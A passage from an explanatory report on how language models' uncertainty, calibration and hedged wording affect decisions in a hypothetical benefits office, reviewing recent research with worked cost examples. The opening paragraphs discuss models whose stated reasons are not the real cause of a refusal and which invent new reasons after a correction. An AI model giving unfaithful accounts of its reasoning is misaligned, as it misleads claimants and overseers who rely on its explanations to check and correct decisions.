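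This harms her when she finds a mistake. If the model misread her hours and she works 20 a week, her income is $14,560 and she qualifies. But if last year's refusal was the real cause, the model may refuse her again after the correction and write new reasons. Her challenge can work only if the decision depends on the facts in the letter, which is another reason to have ordinary software do the arithmetic and apply the limit. Argument-based systems, covered in a later section, try to extend this principle to reasons that aren't arithmetic.

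Other claims depend on a judgement, such as whether an employer's letter about shorter hours is credible. The claimant can't check the result with a calculator, so she relies much more on the stated reason being the real one. The model's reasoning is also more likely to affect the decision in such cases, so a wrong step is more likely to have caused the refusal, and correcting it is more likely to change the outcome.

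The office can look for hidden influences in its own cases by deleting last year's refusal or the caseworker's note and running the claim again. Each version needs several runs, because a single changed answer may be due to chance. If the answer stays the same without the note, the note may still have influenced it, since something else may have been enough to produce that answer by itself. Where the model should not consider the note, leaving it out of the prompt is safer than relying on the model to report the note's influence.

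Mistakes in a model's reasoning can come from outside the model. Jia and Mu compare their altered steps to wrong information from a search tool, a retrieved document or another AI agent. In the benefits office, an earlier component might misread an hourly wage and pass it on as an established fact. On a difficult claim, the model that writes the decision may well rely on that figure. Its stated reasons could then faithfully describe how it reached the decision, even though the wage was wrong.

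## How errors in uncertainty reach later decisions

A misread wage or a contradictory probability harms a claimant only if it changes her result. How often that happens and how much harm it does depend on where the benefits office sets its cut-off and how the rest of the system uses the number.

### The cut-off and the price of missing it

Suppose the office loses $400 when it approves an ineligible claim. It counts a wrongful refusal as a loss of $600, because of the hardship and the appeal. If p is the probability that a claimant is eligible, approving her costs 400(1 − p) on average and refusing her costs 600p. The two are equal when

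p = 400 / (400 + 600) = 0.4

so the office should approve her at 40% or above and refuse her below that. This is a threshold rule: it acts when a probability passes a cut-off set by the costs of the two kinds of error. The cut-off can be far from 50%. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, give the example of a student who may drop out. Unnecessary academic support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so it makes sense to offer support once the chance of dropping out reaches 9%.

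The same formulas give the price of a wrong decision. Approving costs more than refusing by

400(1 − p) − 600p = 1,000 × (0.4 − p)

so deciding the wrong way costs $1,000 times the distance between p and 0.4. Approving a claimant at 30% costs $100 more on average than refusing her, while approving her at 39% costs only $10 more. Here p is the probability that her file supports, which may differ from the one the model gives.

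This leaves out the caseworker. If a review costs $60 and always reaches the right answer, the office should approve a claim automatically only above 85% and refuse it automatically only below 10%, because between those points a review costs less on average than either automatic decision. The office in the first section also approved at 85%, but it refused at 20%, which is too high for these costs because refusing a claim at 15% costs $90 on average. The examples below use the single cut-off of 40% unless they mention a review.

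### Four worked cases

Suppose the model gives a claimant a 45% chance of being eligible and, in a separate call, a 70% chance of not being eligible, which implies a 30% chance that she is. These answers are incoherent because no probability distribution gives both. The office approves her if the developer wrote the first question into the software and refuses her if he wrote the second. One of these decisions must be wrong unless her true probability is exactly 40%, but the loss may be small. Refusing her costs $50 if the file supports 45%, and approving her costs $100 if it supports 30%.

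Averaging the two readings gives 37.5%, which leads to a refusal, but the average may be less accurate than the better reading. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) proposes comparing the evidence and reasoning behind each forecast, which ordinary statistical forecasts don't provide.

A contradiction can also appear when someone splits a question into steps. Asked directly, the model gives a claimant a 45% chance. Asked in steps, it gives a 30% chance that her employer's letter is reliable, a 70% chance that she is eligible if it is, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Together these imply

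0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35

so the direct answer approves her and the steps refuse her. Whichever is right, the other costs $50. This is incoherence too, but it is harder to notice, since no two of the four answers conflict with each other.

The next error comes from misjudging evidence. Suppose among claimants with a certain kind of file, one is eligible for every ten who aren't. A claimant sends in five independent documents, each twice as likely to come from an eligible person as from an ineligible one. Each document doubles the odds, so they rise from 1/10 to 2⁵/10, or 3.2 to one, which is a probability of 76%. A model that treats each document as three times as likely to come from an eligible person gets 3⁵/10, or 24.3 to one, which is 96%.

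This is miscalibration. The model's probabilities could all be consistent with each other, and they would be right if the documents were that informative. They would be incoherent only if the model, when asked about a single document, rated it twice as likely.

With a single cut-off of 40%, the mistake costs nothing, because the office approves her at either 76% or 96%. If the office can also refer claims for review, the mistake leads it to skip a review that would have saved $35 on average. The timing of the error matters more. After only two documents, the correct probability is 29% and the model gives 47%. This error is about the same size, 19 percentage points instead of 20, but it leads to a wrong approval that costs $114.

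A model can make a worse mistake even when it reads each document correctly. If all five documents repeat one statement by the employer, together they should double the odds only once, which gives a probability of 17%. A model that treats them as independent doubles the odds five times and still arrives at 76%. Approving the claimant on that basis costs $233 more than refusing her.

Small errors in probability estimates can also build up along a chain. Suppose a claim passes through ten steps, from scanning the payslips to writing the letter, and the result is right only if every step is. The system treats each step as 99% reliable, but the true figure is 95%. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the system's estimate is that 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of claims will come out right, but only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, do. If a mistake costs $400 and a review costs $60, the office should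 review any claim with more than a 15% risk of a mistake. The system estimates the risk at 10% and skips the review, but the real risk is 40%, so mistakes cost an average of $160 per claim. This is also miscalibration, even though the system's figures are coherent with each other and its estimate for each step is only four points too high.

### Which errors matter

A large contradiction doesn't change the decision when both answers imply probabilities on the same side of the cut-off. If the model gives 90% for "eligible" and 30% for "not eligible", the total is 120%, further from 100% than in the first case. But the second answer implies a 70% chance that the claimant is eligible, so the office approves the claimant whichever answer it uses.

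More generally, an error can change a decision only if it is larger than the distance between the true probability and the cut-off. Suppose claimants' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and the model overestimates all of them by 10 points. The office then wrongly approves everyone between 30% and the 40% cut-off. These are a tenth of all claimants, and each wrong approval costs $50 on average, so the average loss is $5 per claim. If the overestimate is 5 points, the office makes half as many wrong decisions and each costs half as much, so the loss falls to $1.25 per claim. Halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter, so a few large errors can cost more than many small ones.

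Random errors are easier to deal with than persistent ones. Suppose a claimant's true probability is 35% and the model answers 25% half the time and 45% the other half. An office that asks once approves her half the time, for an average loss of $25. An office that asks many times and averages the answers gets 35% and refuses her. If the model always answers 45%, asking again doesn't help, and the loss is $50. The office has to average the answers before applying the cut-off, because a wrongful refusal doesn't make up for someone else's wrongful approval, even if the two errors cancel out in the office's statistics.

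The Dutch book profits that Andrews and Sarkar measured show roughly how much contradictory probabilities could cost the benefits office. If the nearest coherent probabilities were the true ones, contradictions of that size could cost the office at most $2 per claim with their most coherent model and at most $199 with their least coherent one. The losses could be higher, since the nearest coherent probabilities may be wrong too.

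### When the model weighs the costs itself

These calculations assume that ordinary software applies the cut-off. The office could instead tell the model what the two mistakes cost and let it decide. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) splits the resulting loss into two parts. The first comes from errors in the model's stated probability, and the second comes from the model acting differently from what that probability implies. Suppose the true probability is 35%, and the model says 45% but refuses the claim anyway. Acting on the 45% would have cost $50, so the first part is $50. Refusing the claim avoided that loss, so the second part is −$50 and the total is zero. A negative second part fits the evidence that a model's choices sometimes use information missing from its stated probability.

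In small models, the departures are often plain mistakes. Yamin and colleagues turned 200 cases from 20 public datasets into short descriptions and tested six open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Each model first gave a probability from the evidence alone. In a fresh conversation, it received the same evidence with the costs of both errors, gave its probability again and chose whether to act. The study framed the costs in eight ways, such as an insurance policy or a bet, which all implied the same cut-off.

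When the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, a quarter to half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability in the same response. Step-by-step reasoning reduced this to 5–8% in three of the models, but the smaller models still made many more contradictory decisions. Showing the models the costs also shifted their probability estimates by 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation, although the evidence hadn't changed. At the benefits office, a shift of 20 points could cost up to $200 on a single claim.

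The models also failed to notice when they lacked the information to decide. In another test, the researchers replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text in half of the cases and asked what was missing. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models were right 11% to 43% of the time, while always answering "nothing is missing" would have been right 50% of the time.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers and found that the models' choices fell further short of the best policy. Their average score turned strongly negative, most of all on very hard questions. An office that knows what its errors cost therefore has little reason to let a model apply those costs, unless the model's choices turn out better on past claims than a rule the office can write in one line of code.

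### What contradictions cost in practice

The negation test by Li and colleagues shows how often inconsistent probabilities would lead to contradictory decisions. With a cut-off of 50%, a system using Jev's probabilities would accept or reject both a statement and its negation in 6.7% of pairs. For Qwen3.8-27B, the figure was 11.9% with written probabilities and 41.7% with token probabilities. The two probabilities in a pair should sum to 100%. Jev's sums were off by more than 10 points more often than Qwen's written ones, but Qwen's errors were larger when they occurred, so they led to more contradictory decisions.

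Jev's contradictions were also concentrated among uncertain cases. When it gave a statement a probability between 30% and 70%, the sum of its two answers differed from 100% by 14 points on average, compared with 2 points when it was nearly certain. Errors most easily lead to a wrong decision in cases near a cut-off, although each wrong decision there does relatively little harm.

Researchers need to know the correct probability to calculate the actual loss from a decision. *Probability Contracts* (2026) uses problems whose correct probabilities can be computed exactly, so it can measure the loss from each decision as well as the disagreement between answers. The exact probabilities also reveal errors that the answers share, which no coherence test can find.

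*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) directly measured the loss from incoherence in systems with several LLM components, whose probabilities can contradict each other even if each component is coherent by itself. A bettor divided its money in proportion to the system's probabilities, before and after a correction that made them coherent. The correction raised the average logarithm of the payoff by 0.115 per bet, equivalent to a payoff about 12% larger on every bet.

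Nearly all of the benefit came from correcting the worst contradictions. The correction raised the log payoff by 0.221, or about 25% more money, in the quarter of bets with the most incoherence, and made no measurable difference in the half with the least. This matches the calculation above, in which the loss grows faster than the error. The percentages don't apply to the benefits office, because a bettor's stakes change with every change in a probability, while an approval changes only at the cut-off. The loss also depended on the betting rule, and the correction helped less under rules that already corrected part of the contradictions. Neither paper measured losses in decisions about real claimants.

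The evidence on questions split into steps is about accuracy. In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, Joy (2026) compared three methods of classifying 2,500 short texts with Jev and Laya. Laya is a small open model that chooses from a list of labels. The direct method chose from all 50 to 150 specific labels. The second chose a broad category and then a label within it. The third multiplied the probability of every category by the probability of each label within it, and picked the label with the highest result.

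| Texts | Model | Direct | Top category only | All categories weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Jev | 72.2% | 57.0% | 60.4% |
| Factual questions | Laya | 28.8% | 33.4% | 34.4% |
| Customer requests | Jev | 91.0% | 64.6% | 68.1% |
| Customer requests | Laya | 23.1% | 33.9% | 44.4% |
| Requests to a digital assistant | Jev | 83.3% | 65.9% | 66.9% |
| Requests to a digital assistant | Laya | 23.8% | 32.9% | 33.0% |

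Splitting the question made Jev much less accurate and Laya more accurate on all three sets of texts. Jev's errors came mainly from the broad categories. When asked directly, it correctly answered, with certainty, that a request for help with an electricity bill was about paying a bill. When the question was split, it chose the category "utility" and gave banking, where the dataset files that label, a probability of zero. The weighted method therefore ruled out the right answer and chose "calculator". Laya had more to gain because it handled long lists poorly. Reordering the options changed its direct answer in more than 60% of comparisons.

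The office can't tell from the arithmetic whether to trust the claimant's 45% or 35%. It has to test both methods on past claims, and it should check the probabilities as well as the answers. On the requests to a digital assistant, weighting all categories made Laya's answers 9 points more accurate but raised its calibration error from 0.046 to 0.124. A cut-off that worked for the direct answers might therefore work badly for the weighted ones.

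### How a handoff hides doubt

Of Joy's two staged methods, the one that passes only the top category from the first step to the second was less accurate in all six comparisons, by 0.1 to 10.5 points. Suppose a model gives one category 55% and another 45%, and the most likely label within each has a probability of 51% in the first category and 90% in the second. The label in the second category is more likely overall (0.45 × 0.90 = 0.405, against 0.55 × 0.51 = 0.281), but a system that passes on only the first category can't choose it.

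A handoff passes an intermediate result from one component to the next. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that most handoffs lose information about uncertainty. Software usually needs one search query, one tool call or one value in a form field, so a component has to choose before it can pass anything on. In their example, an AI agent might give three search queries probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, or 36%, 34% and 30%. It sends the same query in both cases, so the next component can't tell a confident choice from a near-tie. They call this "confidence laundering" because a doubtful choice now looks like a certain one.

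The benefits office could lose money if the component that reads payslips passes on only the most likely wage. Suppose a blurred payslip might show an hourly wage of $12, $14 or $15, and the component assigns these probabilities of 36%, 34% and 30%. The claimant works 30 hours a week, and the income limit is $20,000 a year. She qualifies only if her wage is $12, which comes to $18,720 a year. Her chance of being eligible is therefore 36%, so the office should refuse her or, better, spend $60 on a review. But the form has room for only one wage, so the component enters $12. The later components make no mistakes, but they calculate an income below the limit from that figure, and the office approves her at an average cost of $256.

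Shi and colleagues prove that a later component can't recover the lost uncertainty from the result, since a confident choice and a near-tie can produce the same result. The proof assumes that the component has only that result. In the benefits office, the later component could reread the payslip and detect the blur. But this repeats the first component's work, and the second reading may be just as arbitrary.

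In one experiment, several models were overconfident in an earlier component's output. Giving them a signal of that component's uncertainty reduced this overconfidence in every model.

Another experiment compared ways of passing a model's uncertainty to a later component. A small model, Qwen-1.5B, used web search to answer questions that require combining several facts. It answered each question 20 times, and the researchers labelled a case uncertain if the answers differed widely in meaning. They then tested how well the later component could identify the uncertain cases from what it received.

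| What the first component passed on | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| The answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| The answer and a description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| The answer and data from the model's internal activity | 0.874 | 89.3% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that a model's internal activity preserves uncertainty that numbers and words leave out. Their experiment supports the weaker conclusion that a model's uncertainty is hard to judge from its answer alone. It can't show that a single number is inadequate, because the researchers labeled cases as uncertain using a single number, the spread of the 20 answers. Passing on that number instead of the poor score they used would have identified every uncertain case.

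The accuracy figures also need a baseline. By one strict definition, 79% of the questions were uncertain. If the labels in the table used the same definition, a component that always guessed "uncertain" would have matched the accuracy achieved with the written descriptions. The experiment tested only whether the later component could detect uncertainty, and one that detects it may still fail to act on it.

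Shi and colleagues acknowledge that people can't easily interpret internal activity, which is a further disadvantage for a public office. A caseworker or a claimant could read a field that lists $12, $14 and $15 with their probabilities, and ordinary software could use it to calculate the 36%. This works when the possible values are few and known in advance, but it is harder for a component that summarises a letter, because the doubt may be about what the employer meant.

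### Uncertainty inherited from earlier steps

If components don't pass on their uncertainty, the office can try to measure it from outside, but checking each step separately isn't enough. Suppose the component that reads a payslip is equally likely to report a wage above or below the limit, and the next component always follows that report. A tester who gives the second component the same report 100 times gets the same decision every time and concludes that the decision is certain. Rerunning the whole process from the payslip would show that the decision changes half the time.

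Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, divide the uncertainty at each step accordingly. They measure it by entropy, which is zero when a decision is always the same and one bit when two decisions are equally likely. If x is the task and y_t is the decision at step t, then

H(y_t | x) = H(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}, x) + I(y_t ; y_1, …, y_{t−1} | x)

The first term on the right is the intrinsic uncertainty, which remains at this step once the earlier decisions are fixed. The second term is the extrinsic uncertainty, which the step inherits because the earlier decisions could have been different. In the payslip example, the second component has no intrinsic uncertainty and one bit of extrinsic uncertainty.

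Calculating the inherited uncertainty exactly would require following every possible earlier decision, and the number of paths multiplies with each step. UProp instead runs the task ten times, and at each step of a run it samples ten possible decisions and continues with one. It estimates the inherited uncertainty from how much the chosen decision differs from the others. If all ten are the same, that step passes on no uncertainty.

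A weakness of this shortcut is that the estimate in its final formula depends only on how much the earlier decisions varied, not on whether the variation affected the later step. Two differently worded searches that return the same documents would still count as a source of uncertainty. The method also compares decisions by the similarity of their text, so it can count a change in wording as a change in substance.

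The researchers tested whether UProp's scores could separate successful runs from failed ones, using five models, including GPT-4.1 Nano and DeepSeek-V3, which are now old. On tasks in a Linux operating system, UProp's average AUROC was 0.771, against 0.748 for the best of seven methods designed for single answers. On questions that required several searches, it was 0.628 against 0.593. UProp beat all seven methods in eight of the ten combinations of model and task. The improvement is fairly consistent but small, and a score of 0.628 is too close to chance for an office to rely on.

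Leaving out the inherited part lowered the score on the Linux tasks by 4 to 7 points, depending on the model. Leaving out the intrinsic part did less harm in four of the five models. Duan and colleagues report that inherited uncertainty accounts for most of the total after the first few steps. This is partly because their method adds a term for each earlier step, so the inherited part tends to grow even if no step is unusually uncertain. The drop in scores is better evidence that earlier uncertainty matters.

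With ten runs and ten samples per step, UProp needs 400 model calls for a claim that takes four steps, although it still did better than most alternatives with far fewer samples. Running it on every claim may take too much computation, but it could make sense to run it on a subset of claims to find out which component introduces the most uncertainty.

### From reliable steps to a reliable result

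The ten-step calculation multiplied the success rates of the steps, which is valid only if mistakes are independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result can be badly wrong even if every step's confidence is perfectly calibrated. For example, if two steps depend on the same coin toss and each succeeds half the time, 50% is the right confidence for each, and multiplying gives 25%. But the true chance that both succeed is 50% if both succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

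For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their successes. A positive correlation makes the chain more reliable than the product suggests. If the benefits office's mistakes all come from the same 5% of files, because those payslips are illegible, each of the ten steps is still 95% reliable, but 95% of claims come out right instead of 60%. If every mistake falls on a different file, only 50% come out right.

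The probability that every step succeeds is the product of each step's success rate among the cases in which all earlier steps succeeded. This is exact whether or not the mistakes are independent. Estimating these rates takes a lot of data, because fewer cases reach each later step without a mistake. If the steps are independent and each is 95% reliable, only about 630 of 1,000 claims would reach the tenth step without a mistake.

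Lin and colleagues measured the correlation in two settings. In chains of linked questions, they found a small positive correlation in only one of four conditions, and it was barely distinguishable from chance. In ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household tasks, success at a step was positively correlated with success at all earlier steps for both models tested. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying the average success rates underestimated the agents' reliability. The 60% in the ten-step example is therefore probably too low for a system that behaves like these agents.

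Positive correlation between steps makes the product of their true success rates too low an estimate of overall success, so it can't explain why the system that expected 90% estimated too high. As Lin and colleagues point out, an estimate that is too high is a reason to check the confidence reported at each step.

Their experiments suggest that this confidence is often of little use. They followed four models through tasks of up to 50 steps and compared each agent's stated confidence with whether it eventually succeeded. The stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task. An office should therefore check calibration separately at each stage of a claim, as well as for each type of contract.

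The multiplication also assumes that no later step can repair a mistake. Many agents retry a failed search or revise a plan, and a caseworker may correct a misread wage before any letter goes out. With such corrections, ten steps that are each 95% reliable can produce a good result much more than 60% of the time.

When to intervene depends on more than the risk of failure. Lin and colleagues define the value of an intervention as the expected result if someone intervenes now minus the expected result if the system continues. The same risk of a mistake can justify very different responses, because an agent can close the wrong file after opening it but can't undo an email to the wrong recipient. In the benefits office, a 40% risk matters less in a draft that a caseworker will check anyway than in a refusal letter about to be posted. If the office sends the claim to a caseworker, the caseworker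 is the last to receive the model's uncertainty and has to interpret it from a percentage or a few words.

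## Uncertainty put into words, and what readers do with it

When the benefits office refers a claim, the caseworker may read a sentence such as "The extra shifts probably end in March." The word "probably" helps her only if the model tends to write it when it is unsure and leave it out when it is sure. She also has to respond to it sensibly, for instance by reading the employer's letter herself. Models' wording often does not match their confidence. Experiments suggest that showing readers uncertainty can change how much they check without making their decisions more accurate.

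### Measuring the match between wording and confidence

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduced the usual measure of faithful uncertainty. The measure splits a response into separate claims, called assertions. A second language model acts as a judge and gives each assertion a decisiveness score between 0 and 1. The score is the probability a reader would assign to the assertion based only on its wording. The researchers then ask the first model the same question 20 more times, and the judge counts how many of the new answers contradict the assertion. The model's intrinsic confidence in the assertion is the share of new answers that don't contradict it.

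Suppose the model writes "The extra shifts end in March", which has a decisiveness of 1. Of the 20 new answers, 13 also give March and 7 give May. The intrinsic confidence is 1 − 7/20 = 0.65, so the faithfulness of the assertion is

1 − |1 − 0.65| = 0.65

If the model had written "I think the extra shifts end in March" and the judge had scored this at 0.7, the faithfulness would have been 0.95. If it had written "There is a slight chance that the extra shifts end in March" and the judge had scored this at 0.1, the faithfulness would have been 0.45. The measure therefore penalises too much hedging as well as too little. A response with several assertions gets the average of their scores.

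Averaging faithfulness over all of a model's answers would give a high score to a model that always sounds certain, as long as its intrinsic confidence is usually high. If its average confidence is 0.9, it scores 0.9. Yona, Aharoni and Geva therefore sort the answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average the bins to get conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). This gives the rare low-confidence answers as much weight as the common high-confidence ones, so a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5.

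### What counts as a good score

A cMFG of 1 means that wording and confidence match perfectly. Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording has nothing to do with its confidence, but such a model can score much higher. If a model words every assertion with the same decisiveness d, and its confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, its score is

1 − [d² + (1 − d)²] / 2

| How every assertion sounds | Decisiveness | cMFG |
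|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Very likely | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| Probable | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| As likely as not | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A model could thus score 0.75 by wording every answer as if it had a 50% chance of being right, which would be no help to a caseworker. A low score is good evidence that a model's wording doesn't match its confidence, but even a score of 0.7 doesn't show that the two match. In their later paper on hallucinations, Yona and colleagues put the best models of early 2026 at 0.5 to 0.7 and conclude that the models' wording is weakly aligned with their confidence, but such scores could also occur with no alignment at all.

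### How models have scored

The 2024 experiment used factual questions and five models from OpenAI and Google. Without special instructions, the models never hedged, even when their repeated answers disagreed, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling the models to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about obscure subjects. But the models also hedged answers they gave consistently and stated inconsistent ones without hedging.

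*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets, including maths and science questions. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without an instruction to express uncertainty, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of four simple instructions for each dataset. Larger and generally more capable models scored little better. Tulu 3, with 70 billion parameters, reached 0.50, while a Qwen model with 1.5 billion reached 0.59.

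Some of the lowest scores may be artefacts, because the score becomes unstable when few or no answers fall into some of the bins. Two models scored 0.00 on one dataset, which would require their wording and confidence to be at opposite extremes in every answer. Correlations avoid this problem and also show little relation between wording and confidence. Only two of the 16 models had a statistically significant positive correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence.

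The same researchers then tried longer prompts, which they named MetaFaith. The most successful type describes the model as highly aware of how sure it is and gives examples of hedges. It raised GPT-4o mini's score on the questions about obscure subjects from 0.57 to 0.75. Prompts with the hedging examples but without the description reached about 0.69, so roughly two thirds of the gain came from encouraging the model to hedge. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, since hedging every answer equally can also produce 0.75. People preferred the MetaFaith answers to those from a simple instruction 83% of the time, but a reader can't tell from one answer whether a hedge matches the model's confidence.

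*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models given a MetaFaith prompt scored 0.61 (GPT-5), 0.66 (Gemini 3 Flash) and 0.70 (Gemini 3.1 Pro), averaged over ten datasets. Developers have since replaced all three. The paper's revised score, cMFG*, covers only the range of confidence that a model shows. This fixes the empty-bin problem but inflates the score for uninformative wording even more. If a model's confidence runs evenly from 0.6 to 1, a constant decisiveness of 0.8 earns 0.90. GPT-5's 0.61 is therefore a clear failure, since it could have scored higher by using the same hedge every time.

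### Where the measure can go wrong

All of these scores depend on a model's judgement of how decisive a sentence sounds. Liu, Yona and colleagues compared such judges with human ratings of common hedges. Their own judge's scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings, compared with only 0.21 for the 2024 setup, although its creators had found general agreement with people in a smaller check.

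Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that the human data behind these checks covered only 18 phrases, such as "highly likely". They collected 50,000 ratings of 10,000 hedged sentences. With the 2024 instructions, GPT-5 typically missed the average human rating by about 17 points out of 100, compared with 7 points for a small model trained on such ratings. In the example above, a 17-point error that scored "I think" at 0.87 instead of 0.70 would lower the faithfulness score from 0.95 to 0.78.

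These results may understate the difficulty, because Tao and colleagues kept only ratings close to the average for sentences meant to express the same level of confidence. This removed about three quarters of the ratings. Some of those came from careless raters, but others may reflect real disagreement about how sure a sentence sounds. If so, two caseworkers could draw different conclusions from the same "probably", even if the model had used the word perfectly.

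The estimate of intrinsic confidence also depends on how a method counts answers that don't mention an assertion. Suppose 12 of the 20 new answers support the assertion, 2 contradict it and 6 don't mention it. The 2024 method counts only contradictions, which gives 0.90. MetaFaith also counts each of the 6 omissions as half a contradiction, which gives 0.75.

The most serious limit for the benefits office is that the measure does not depend on whether the answer is correct. Suppose the model misreads a claimant's monthly pay as weekly pay in all 20 runs and states the result without hedging. Because the runs agree, its wording is perfectly faithful and scores 1, and the caseworker gets no warning of the error.

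A hedge can also match the model's confidence but leave out the reason for the uncertainty, which the caseworker needs to know. "She may qualify" might mean that the payslip is blurred, that the rule is ambiguous or that next year's shifts are unknown. The caseworker could ask for a clearer copy in the first case and consult a supervisor in the second. In the third, no document would settle the question. Yona and colleagues therefore argue that a model should identify the source of its uncertainty and choose its words accordingly. The cMFG score does not measure whether a model does this.

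### Whether a hedge has a stable meaning

A model might use hedges differently from people but still consistently. If "perhaps" always went with 80% confidence, readers could learn to interpret it that way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets for this consistency. For each hedge, they calculated a model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences that contained it, then checked how well this average predicted the model's confidence in other sentences with the same hedge.

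Depending on the model, the prediction was off by an average of 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. For GPT-5, the average error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A caseworker who had learned what "likely" meant in GPT-5's answers about payslips could therefore be badly misled by the same word in its answers about employers' letters.

Models also had similar levels of confidence when they used different hedges. Each model's ranking of hedges by confidence was fairly consistent across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan excluded unhedged sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. The office would do better to treat any hedge as a reason to look again than to distinguish "likely" from "probably".

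### Hesitation in written reasoning

Reasoning models often write phrases like "wait, let me check that" before they answer, which a caseworker could easily take for doubt. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language reflects the model's confidence. They scored how decisive the language was in each reasoning step and estimated the model's confidence from its internal activity, from its token probabilities, and by having it continue ten times from the same point.

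The two models tested most fully, QwQ-32B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, had average cMFG* scores of 0.66 to 0.78. The result depended heavily on how confidence was estimated. Across whole chains of reasoning, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with confidence from token probabilities but only 0.10 with confidence from repeated continuations. Token probabilities partly reflect how predictable the wording is, so repeated continuations are the better guide to whether the model would reach the same step again.

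Training a model to reason at length made it sound less sure without making it much less confident. Gani and colleagues compared a Qwen model with a version trained on long chains of reasoning. On graduate-level questions, average decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, but confidence measured from token probabilities fell only from 0.91 to 0.82. The faithfulness score, which reflects how well the two match, dropped from 0.85 to 0.68. The original model's 0.85 was not much of an achievement, though, because the model was confident in nearly all its answers and rarely expressed doubt.

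Hesitant language may still be useful to the model, for instance by leading it to recheck a sum, but it is a poor guide for a caseworker. A MetaFaith prompt made the reasoning models' answers more accurate but left the average match between wording and confidence almost unchanged. These models are well behind current ones, and this report has no comparable results for their successors.

### How readers respond to uncertainty

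Earlier experiments gave some reason to think that readers can make good use of expressed doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in the paper's title, participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but...") expresses much the same doubt, but its effects were weaker and not statistically significant.

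*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. Readers who saw the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, readers' confidence moved closer to the models', and readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is the most direct evidence that faithful wording would help people. But the researchers had to match the wording to the models' confidence themselves, and the cMFG results suggest that models don't reliably do this on their own.

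*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which explanations made 308 people rely more on an AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Links to sources and contradictions within an explanation both reduced reliance on wrong answers. A visible contradiction is therefore useful to a reviewer. If a benefits office's model gives a claimant a 50% chance of being eligible and an 80% chance of being ineligible, showing the caseworker only one of these numbers hides a contradiction that might have made her look more closely.

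### An experiment with three displays

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether it matters which part of an answer the uncertainty is attached to. They recruited 275 people in the United States and excluded 83 who failed screening or attention checks. Nearly all of the remaining 192 had a university degree, and none had a medical job. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with the help of answers GPT-4o mini had written in advance, four of them right and four wrong. Participants could follow the links in an answer or search the web before deciding.

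The researchers split the participants into four equal groups. One saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a single percentage that the model had written for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The last group saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red, based on their token probabilities.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Said they relied on the AI's answer | Right answers | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
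|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 47% | 68% | 66% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 66% | 56% | 65% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Diagram of arguments | 67% | 51% | 74% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 73% | 58% | 64% | 65% | 4.16 |

(The paper's text gives slightly different figures for agreement with wrong answers, including 52% with no display and 57% with shaded words.)

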